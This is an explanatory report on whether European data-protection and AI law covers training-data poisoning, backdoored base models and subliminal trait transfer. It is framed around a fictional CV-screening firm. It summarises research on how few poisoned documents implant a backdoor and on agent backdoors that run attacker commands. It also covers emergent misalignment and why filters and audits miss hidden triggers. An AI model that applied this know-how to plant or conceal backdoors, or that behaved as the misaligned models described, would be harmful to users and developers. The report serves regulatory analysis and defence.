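# Do European data governance rules protect AI training data from poisoning and hidden behavioural effects?

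## How training data shapes a model, and which European rules could apply

AI models learn from training data, which includes web pages, books, images, records of past decisions and, increasingly, text written by other AI models. The European Union regulates this data mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects information about people, and the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and models. Two cybersecurity laws are also relevant. Training data can give a model behaviour that its developer never wanted, with or without an attacker's involvement. It is much less clear how far the European rules address this problem than how they address privacy.

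### From data to behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training sets those weights. The training program takes a passage from the data, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and measures how far off the predictions were. The usual measure is

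L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is small when the model gave the actual text a high probability. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L and moves on to the next passage. After enough passages, the weights encode whatever helped predict the data, including grammar and facts but also associations, such as which kinds of people the texts tend to praise.

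Developers usually train a model in two rounds. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as the stage at which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training gives the model tendencies as well as abilities, and the developer may not want all of them. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job by training it on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as a few thousand good answers to customers' questions. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

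A trained model's behaviour is hard for regulators to check because the model contains no list of rules for an inspector to read. Anyone who wants to know what it does mostly has to run it, which only shows how it responds to the inputs they try. A passage can also change the model's weights without looking wrong to a human reader, because the training program adjusts them in the same way for honest and planted text.

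### How unwanted behaviour gets in

Data poisoning means manipulating a model's training data to change how the model behaves. For example, a vitamin seller that wants chatbots to recommend its brand could publish hundreds of pages praising it and wait for AI developers to collect them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the common practice of scraping data from many public sources makes models more vulnerable to poisoning.

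In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or another component that a developer then builds on. For instance, someone could alter a free translation model so that it garbles one politician's name, then upload the altered copy. Any model developed from that copy would start with the same fault.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can install one by either kind of poisoning. In the textbook example from image recognition, the model labels pictures correctly unless they contain a small square of white pixels, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and notice.

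Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model or another program rather than collected from the world. For example, a bank that is not allowed to share its customers' records can use a program to generate records for a million fictional customers that are statistically similar to the real ones.

Trait transfer occurs when one model picks up a preference or tendency from data that another model generated, even when the data does not mention that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026; LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses little compute) describes the standard demonstration, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes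 answers with cats, although that data contains nothing about animals.

Security terminology fits trait transfer poorly. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as requiring an adversary and expressly exclude flaws that cause failures without one. That boundary is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks, but a legal rule with the same boundary would not cover a model that acquired a bad tendency by accident.

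### Three things that "data governance" can mean

People use "data governance" for at least three different aims, and a company can achieve one of them while failing at another.

Personal data protection concerns the people whom the data describes. It covers, for example, whether a company may keep a job applicant's CV, for how long, and what the applicant can do about it. Dataset quality concerns whether the data is relevant, representative, complete and free from errors. Behavioural integrity means that the trained model behaves as its developer intended and has no tendencies that someone planted, or that it picked up from another model, through its training data.

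Whether training data is lawful and accurate is a separate question from how it affects a model's behaviour. The number sequences in the cat experiment contain no personal data, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find ordinary lists of numbers, yet they can change what the second model does. Conversely, a developer could train a well-behaved model on medical records that the developer had no right to hold.

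Privacy and behavioural integrity conflict most over synthetic data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added an Article 4a on the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. One of its conditions is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not do the job. The article therefore treats synthetic data as the safer choice, and it usually is safer for the people in the records. However, training on synthetic data can also introduce behavioural tendencies into a model.

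### A CV-screening company and four things that could happen to it

Kandidat, a fictional company used here to test the rules, sells employers a system that ranks job applicants. The company starts with an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It fine-tunes the model on career-advice pages from the web, old CVs with recruiters' verdicts, and synthetic job interviews written by another AI model. Kandidat uses synthetic interviews because real ones are scarce and full of personal details.

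Kandidat's product falls under the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, the strictest rules that still allow a product to be sold. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies a tool that analyses CVs and produces a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is not classified as high-risk.

Four things could go wrong with Kandidat's training data:

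1. An outsider plants documents in the scraped data. The seller of a worthless certificate publishes career-advice pages that treat it as the mark of an excellent applicant. Kandidat collects the pages, and its system starts to favour people who hold the certificate.
2. Kandidat builds on a backdoored model. Someone tampered with the open-weight model before Kandidat downloaded it. The system ranks applicants normally unless a CV contains one odd misspelling, which sends that CV to the top.
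3. Synthetic data passes on a trait with no attacker. The model that wrote the interviews has a slight preference for people with unbroken careers. The interviews never bring up career breaks, but after fine-tuning Kandidat's system marks down parents who are returning to work.
4. An insider alters the training data. An engineer, or an AI agent with permission to edit the files, changes the recruiters' verdicts on applicants from one university.

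The cases differ in who, if anyone, caused the damage and in where Kandidat could have noticed it. Kandidat might catch the altered verdicts in the fourth case by checking its own files, since it could compare the verdicts with the originals. That check would reveal nothing in the second case, because the damage came with the downloaded weights. The third case has no culprit or break-in, and a reviewer might find no sentence in the interviews to strike out.

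### How EU product law works

The AI Act is product law. It regulates high-risk systems in much the same way that the EU regulates toys or lifts, under common rules known as the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission lists three acts in that framework: a 2008 regulation on accreditation, a 2008 decision that serves as a template for new product laws, and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance.

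The law states what a product must achieve, usually in broad terms. European standards organisations set out the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC, which write most of these standards, defend this as a division of tasks between legislators and technical experts. They argue that the detail can change without a new law because they review standards every five years.

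A company does not have to follow a harmonised standard, but it has a strong reason to. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. If Kandidat did not follow the standard, it would have to show by other means that its system complied. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, so much depends on whether the standard addresses backdoors or trait transfer.

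The product must go through a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The AI Act defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements (European Commission, *Article 3*). For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body has to take part. For recruitment tools, the provider does the assessment itself. Kandidat is the provider here because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. After the assessment, it adds the CE marking to indicate that the product conforms.

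After the sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. They can investigate a product and order its provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers. In Kandidat's case, no public authority would have had any reason to examine the system before this stage. If the system had a backdoor, an authority would probably have reason to look only after somebody had used the trigger and been found out.

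All this depends heavily on standards, and most of those for the AI Act do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. *Uncertainty in Standardisation*, a policy brief from the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that a court ruling has also weakened the whole standards system by leaving it unclear who must have free access to harmonised standards and what copyright in them is worth.

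### The laws that could apply

The GDPR governs what organisations do with personal data. It covers the real CVs in Kandidat's training set, and it would cover a synthetic interview that still pointed to an identifiable person. The AI Act does not change the GDPR, so Kandidat has to comply with both.

The AI Act is the obvious place to look for a rule on behavioural integrity. It bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems and puts separate duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. A recital in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lists "unpredictable model behaviour", bias and attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own, so this one is evidence of what the legislators intended but does not establish that the articles achieve it.

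The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The older Cybersecurity Act, from 2019, gives the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, its mandate and creates a framework for European cybersecurity certificates.

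Under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, Kandidat is a downstream provider, because it did not make the model it uses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Kandidat's fine-tuning will take far less than that.

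The duties therefore stay with the model's original developer, who must normally give downstream providers documentation that includes where the training data came from and how the developer curated it. The developer may be exempt from this if the model is not classed as posing systemic risk and the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and other details made public. It must still publish a summary of the training content. So a company that picks an open model may get the weights but little information about the data behind them, which is what it would most want to know in the second case.

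### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. The stated reasons were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
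| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission can enforce the general-purpose model duties, with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices |

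At the end of 2026, the developer of Kandidat's base model already has duties under the AI Act, but Kandidat does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The GDPR applies to both whenever they handle personal data.

Kandidat could also stay outside the high-risk requirements for longer than the table suggests. If it lawfully puts its system on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither the article nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is unclear whether further fine-tuning on new synthetic interviews, with no other change to the software, would count as a change of design.

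## Experiments and field cases of corrupted and synthetic training data

Researchers have run experiments relevant to each of the four ways Kandidat's training data could go wrong, but some of the results are much more convincing than others. Nearly all the experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because studying the effects of pre-training data means training a model from scratch, often dozens of times. Few organisations can afford to do that with a large model.

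### How many bad documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, and that their percentage of the training data hardly mattered. Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

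The researchers trained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

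The experiment tested a relatively harmless backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

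Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more worrying behaviour. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles an attack by an insider who can edit Kandidat's fine-tuning files.

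The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one crude behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour may need more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

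### What a spot check would find

Suppose a training set contains 100 million documents, 250 of them bad, and an auditor reads 10,000 chosen at random. The probability that the auditor comes across at least one bad document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read roughly 1.2 million documents. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad document on sight.

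Spot checks work much better on small datasets. If Kandidat had 20,000 fine-tuning files and an insider had altered 250 of them, a random sample of 1,000 would include about twelve altered files. The auditor would still need the original verdicts to see that those files had been changed.

An automated filter can read every document, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it has to catch nearly all of the planted text. If it catches 90%, an attacker can make up for that by planting ten times as much.

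### From the web into the model

Developers discard most of what they collect from the web, which is another obstacle for an outsider such as the certificate seller in the first case. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted reader comment would survive this filtering. The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and posted nothing on live sites.

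They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these gives the share of all pages through which a planted comment could reach the training set:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training corpus the researchers studied. No online advertisements got through, because the crawler saves a page before they load. The estimate for comments may be too high, since some sites have protection against automated posting that the researchers could not see. It also depends on a single developer's filters.

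An attacker who gets text into the training set still needs it to affect the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault. This is close to what the certificate seller wants. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points. After ordinary, poison-free instruction training, only 2.6 points of that shift remained, though the smallest model kept more of the effect.

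In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a different kind of behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models three rounds of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. In the most successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. After all the clean training, that backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

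These percentages are higher than the success rate for a single attempt, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one success as enough. With a rarer trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. And 0.1% of the data is a lot of text, around 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, the backdoor with the rarer trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. These results provide no evidence that a few hundred web pages could hijack an agent.

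Clean training nearly erased a preference for Citroën but left a backdoor in place. This may be partly because of how the planted text was written, since Hu and colleagues also got much weaker results with a different style of document. Another plausible reason is that clean training corrects behaviour that comes up while it is under way. A general preference has many chances to come up, while a backdoor stays dormant if the clean data never contains the trigger.

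In the best-known earlier work on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. They did not show that an outsider could insert a backdoor through pre-training data. Hu and colleagues have now shown this, at least for small models.

The poisoned models looked normal, which is the study's most troubling finding for a company that downloads a model, as Kandidat does in the second case. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on average on a set of standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks.

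### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Someone who read the right document in the poisoning experiments above might have noticed something odd, but that is much less likely with trait transfer. In the cat experiment described earlier, from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), the researchers discard every answer from the "teacher" model that contains anything except numbers and separators. The "student" model starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction that gave the teacher its preference.

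*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* repeats the experiment with 10,000 sequences. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B, originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. In its simplest version, both models start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher acquires a trait through one small training step Δ, so its weights become θ₀ + Δ. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's output on some input x, which can be anything at all. If squared error measures the difference between their outputs, the student's step is approximately

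s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and J is a table of how much each output on x changes when each weight changes. The inner product of the two steps tells us whether they point in similar directions:

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Since a square cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's step increased its preference for cats, a small enough step by the student will generally increase the student's preference too, even if x is a list of numbers. The two models must share a starting point, because otherwise their tables J differ and the expression is no longer a square.

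The theorem covers one tiny step and does not determine how strong the effect will be. In the animal experiments, the teacher usually got its preference from an instruction rather than training, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

In practice the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that it mostly vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) differed between training and testing. With no system prompt, the wolf figure was about 13%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on.

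A shared base model also mattered in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, where transfer largely failed between different model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that part of this direction is specific to that model. Text written by a model with the trait therefore fits that model's direction better than another model's.

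Kandidat could still be at risk if its synthetic interviews came from a different model family. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed hidden preferences between families by using ordinary written answers instead of numbers, and succeeded with most of the combinations they tried. In a follow-up with three more student models, the share of answers naming the preferred person or religion ranged from 6% to 96%, compared with zero for models trained on clean data. The researchers suggest, but have not confirmed, that different models learn similar associations between styles of wording and particular topics, which would let text transmit a preference between families when numbers could not.

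Unlike Souly and colleagues, they found that the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. Most of their datasets contained only poisoned examples. A few hundred poisoned answers in a large dataset might therefore do little. But a company that gets all of its synthetic data from one model could easily have a dataset in which every example carries the same tendency.

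A developer who suspects a trait may also test for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines 30 colour preferences and finds that a teacher's preference for one colour can strengthen the student's preference for another, sometimes more than it strengthens the student's preference for the teacher's colour. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found effects outside text. They trained a student on number sequences and then used it as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's request. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

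The problem may also not show up as a drop in quality. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts trait transfer with model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained over several generations on AI-written text. Trait transfer can occur in a single round of training and need not make the student model worse at its task.

These experiments are weaker evidence for Kandidat's third case than they might seem, because researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference. The model that wrote Kandidat's interviews has only a slight preference for unbroken careers, and nobody intended it. The mechanism does not depend on intent, so an accidental trait should also be able to pass on. It is still unclear whether a weak trait does so often enough to matter.

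### Narrow training with broad effects

Plainly bad training data can have effects far beyond what someone reading it would expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced this effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

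*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports affected models from three families in the same way as insecure code. Such a model may still refuse directly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests could miss the change.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain why the behaviour spreads. A model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but training tends to produce a model that behaves badly in general, because that solution is more stable and fits the training data with a lower loss. The researchers had to add a penalty during training to get the narrow version.

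Removing openly bad examples may not be enough to prevent this, since data that passes a safety screen could still have a similar effect.

### When clean data makes the problem worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding good data strengthens the effect of bad data, although one would expect it to dilute that effect or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

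In one experiment, a teacher model that always answers in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for users with one particular name. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists that the normal model had made for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it contained another name. Without the clean lists, a twentyfold increase in poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

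The clean lists probably matter because they separate two possible causes of the German. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so nothing links the German to the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the cue the student can learn to associate with German. Similarly, if a child always has peanuts and milk together and always gets a rash, either food could be responsible, but a few days of milk without peanuts and without a rash would show that it was the peanuts.

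Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each preceded by an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced most of the cheating examples with clean ones, the rate under the same instruction rose to 15.7%, but under a normal instruction it stayed close to the untrained model's level.

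The experiments used small models and covered only fine-tuning, not pre-training. Clean data also does not always have this effect. It made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and unrelated text usually had much less effect than text that closely resembled the poison. The result is still a problem for anyone who checks datasets one at a time. Kandidat could train a test model on its synthetic interviews, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing them with clean interviews from another source.

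Clarke and colleagues also saw German answers after updating all the weights of a second model, although these mostly faded with more training. So calling trait transfer a "LoRA artifact" seems a little too strong, but the transfer does seem less stable without LoRA.

### The Pravda network

The most widely reported case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Few people read the sites, and investigators concluded that the network was really aimed at AI models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

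In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. The Decoder reports that the audit used 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. According to Ridl, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to four chatbots several times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that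 reputable media had not covered. They call these gaps "data voids", where a chatbot searching the web finds only Pravda's coverage. A small informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also failed to reproduce NewsGuard's result.

Much of the argument conflates live retrieval with training. In live retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while answering and reads what it finds. The model's weights do not change, and the influence ends when the search engine drops the page. In training, the text changes the weights, and taking down the website afterwards does not undo that. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data".

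The direct links in NewsGuard's audit suggest retrieval, since a chatbot normally gets a link from a search. A model that had absorbed a false claim from its training data would probably repeat it without citing anything, so the low number of links in the later study is little evidence about training. An auditor could separate the two by asking the same questions with web search switched off, or by comparing models trained with and without the Pravda sites, but the published accounts describe neither test. The case is therefore decent evidence that somebody is trying to influence chatbots and that search can bring propaganda into their answers, but weak evidence of successful data poisoning.

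The difference has legal consequences. If Kandidat's system looked up certificates on the web while ranking an applicant, a planted page could distort the ranking even with perfect training data, and a rule about training data would not prevent this.

### Better evidence that training matters

Stronger evidence comes from ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found matches for material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. This was 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

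They then trained a model on the material, which the Pravda audits had not done. After extra pre-training on 6,400 of these documents, Llama-2-13b gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The model did not use web search. However, the documents were added after the model's normal training, and they might have had less influence if they had been scattered among billions of others.

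The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Human judges who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this cross-country result is a correlation. The commercial models could also complete distinctive state media phrases from memory, and Messing, a co-author of the paper, later found that newer models do this substantially more often.

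State media can affect AI models without any attack on a developer. They write mainly for human readers, and the effect on models may be a side effect. A government that learns of it has a reason to produce more of this material, and it would then be hard to say when publishing becomes poisoning.

### Detection and defences

Filters work well against crude attacks. When Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on an older backdoor that relied on a conspicuous word, the filters removed every poisoned example. Against the researchers' own attack, which plants hidden preferences, the main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told an AI judge how the attack worked and what its target was. They tested eleven defences on the data in total, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the attack.

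A developer can also select data by its source, which doesn't require recognising bad documents. The TildeOpen team excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Graf and colleagues suggest treating reader comments separately from a page's main text, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to find additions. For synthetic data, the equivalent would be a record of which model wrote it and under what instructions. Such records would let Kandidat trace a problem to its source, but they would not prove that the data is safe.

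Other methods change the training itself. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far the student model's internal activity could move towards an unwanted trait. This cut the transfer of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. The defence targets a specific trait, so the developer has to know which one to guard against.

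The same difficulty affects inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the training examples an explicit instruction to show the unwanted behaviour. The model is meant to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show it otherwise. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that the method has reduced trait transfer but that success can depend on how precisely the instruction names the trait. The instruction can also become a trigger itself, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment.

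*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. So far the evidence comes from a single model. The method also assumes that the trait shows up consistently across different tasks, which might not be true of a trait that appears only after a trigger.

Developers can also examine the finished model. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student model in their experiments from its weights alone. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports detecting one type of hidden trait with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It describes behaviour that depends on a condition as the main remaining risk.

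Draganov and colleagues found the same limit. When they asked their models about their preferences, an AI judge flagged something unusual in every test of the version without a trigger, but it also flagged 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. A widely used automated auditing tool could barely distinguish either version from the clean model.

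Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command an agent issues before it runs. This can work whatever the trigger is, because the agent has to issue the harmful command at some point. It would not help Kandidat much, because a CV that a backdoor moves to the top of the list looks the same as one that got there on merit.

### What this means for regulation

A legal limit on the percentage of errors in a dataset would not prevent planted backdoors. A limit of 0.01% would allow 10,000 bad documents in a dataset of 100 million, forty times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Requiring inspection of the data would help against altered verdicts and crude attacks, but would do little against number lists or short answers that look normal to every reader. A rule on behavioural integrity must therefore also cover the origin of the data and the behaviour of the trained model.

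If the rule is worded to cover only attacks, it leaves out traits that a synthetic dataset passes on by accident, and perhaps state media too. The downloaded model in Kandidat's second case falls outside the rule if the rule covers only data that the provider collects itself.

Testing the finished system is necessary, but a backdoored model can pass accuracy tests and standard benchmarks. Tests for backdoors have to look for triggers, and no current method is guaranteed to find them all. The law therefore could not reasonably require proof that a model has no hidden behaviour, but it could require providers to keep records of where their data and base model came from, test the final mixture as well as its parts, search for triggered behaviour with the best methods available, and monitor the system after it goes on sale.

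## The text and enforcement of data protection law

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This includes much of Kandidat's training data. The GDPR requires accuracy, security and an assessment of risks, which raises the question of whether Europe needs a separate rule against poisoning. However, it does not cover a web page that praises a certificate without naming anyone.

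Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Kandidat is the controller when it trains its system on old CVs. When an employer uses the system to rank applicants, the employer is normally the controller, although it knows far less than Kandidat about the training data.

### What triggers each duty

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. It protects people from false records. If Kandidat's files wrongly record that a recruiter rejected an applicant who got the job, Kandidat has to correct the entry.

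The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) distinguishes "statistical accuracy", meaning how often a system gets the answer right, from "accuracy", the legal principle. Poor statistical accuracy can still raise a problem under the legal principle, because a poorly tested system may produce false information about real people, such as an invented criminal record. The principle is harder to apply to a low ranking, which is a judgement and may contain no factual error.

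Article 5(1)(f), on integrity and confidentiality, requires appropriate security for personal data. Article 32 spells out that duty but is ambiguous about model behaviour. It lists dangers to personal data, such as alteration and unauthorised disclosure, which suggests that it covers a change in behaviour only if someone has interfered with personal data. But it also covers the integrity and resilience of "processing systems and services". A system that an attacker has secretly trained to favour one certificate has arguably lost its integrity, whatever kind of data the attacker used.

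Article 32 also requires controllers to ensure that anyone working under their authority handles personal data only on instructions. This applies to the engineer in Kandidat's fourth case but not to an AI agent that edits the same files, because the article refers to a "natural person". Under the general duty of security, Kandidat would still have to limit what the agent could change.

Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to build the GDPR's principles into their processing from the planning stage. It adds no new principle, so it covers a model's behaviour only as far as accuracy, security or fairness does. It does not bind manufacturers, and a recital says only that they should be "encouraged" to consider data protection. If Kandidat sells software that employers run on their own computers, Article 25 applies to Kandidat's handling of the old CVs, but the employers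 are responsible for the ranking of new applicants.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A system that ranks job applicants will almost always need one. The model's behaviour is relevant to the assessment because an unfair ranking is a risk to applicants whatever caused it. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes. However, the article prescribes no test for poisoning or backdoors, so a company unaware of them could complete the assessment without considering either.

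The definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), comes closest to describing poisoning. A breach is a failure of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The alteration can be accidental, so a breach does not require an attacker. But it must affect personal data, and a change in a model's behaviour is not enough.

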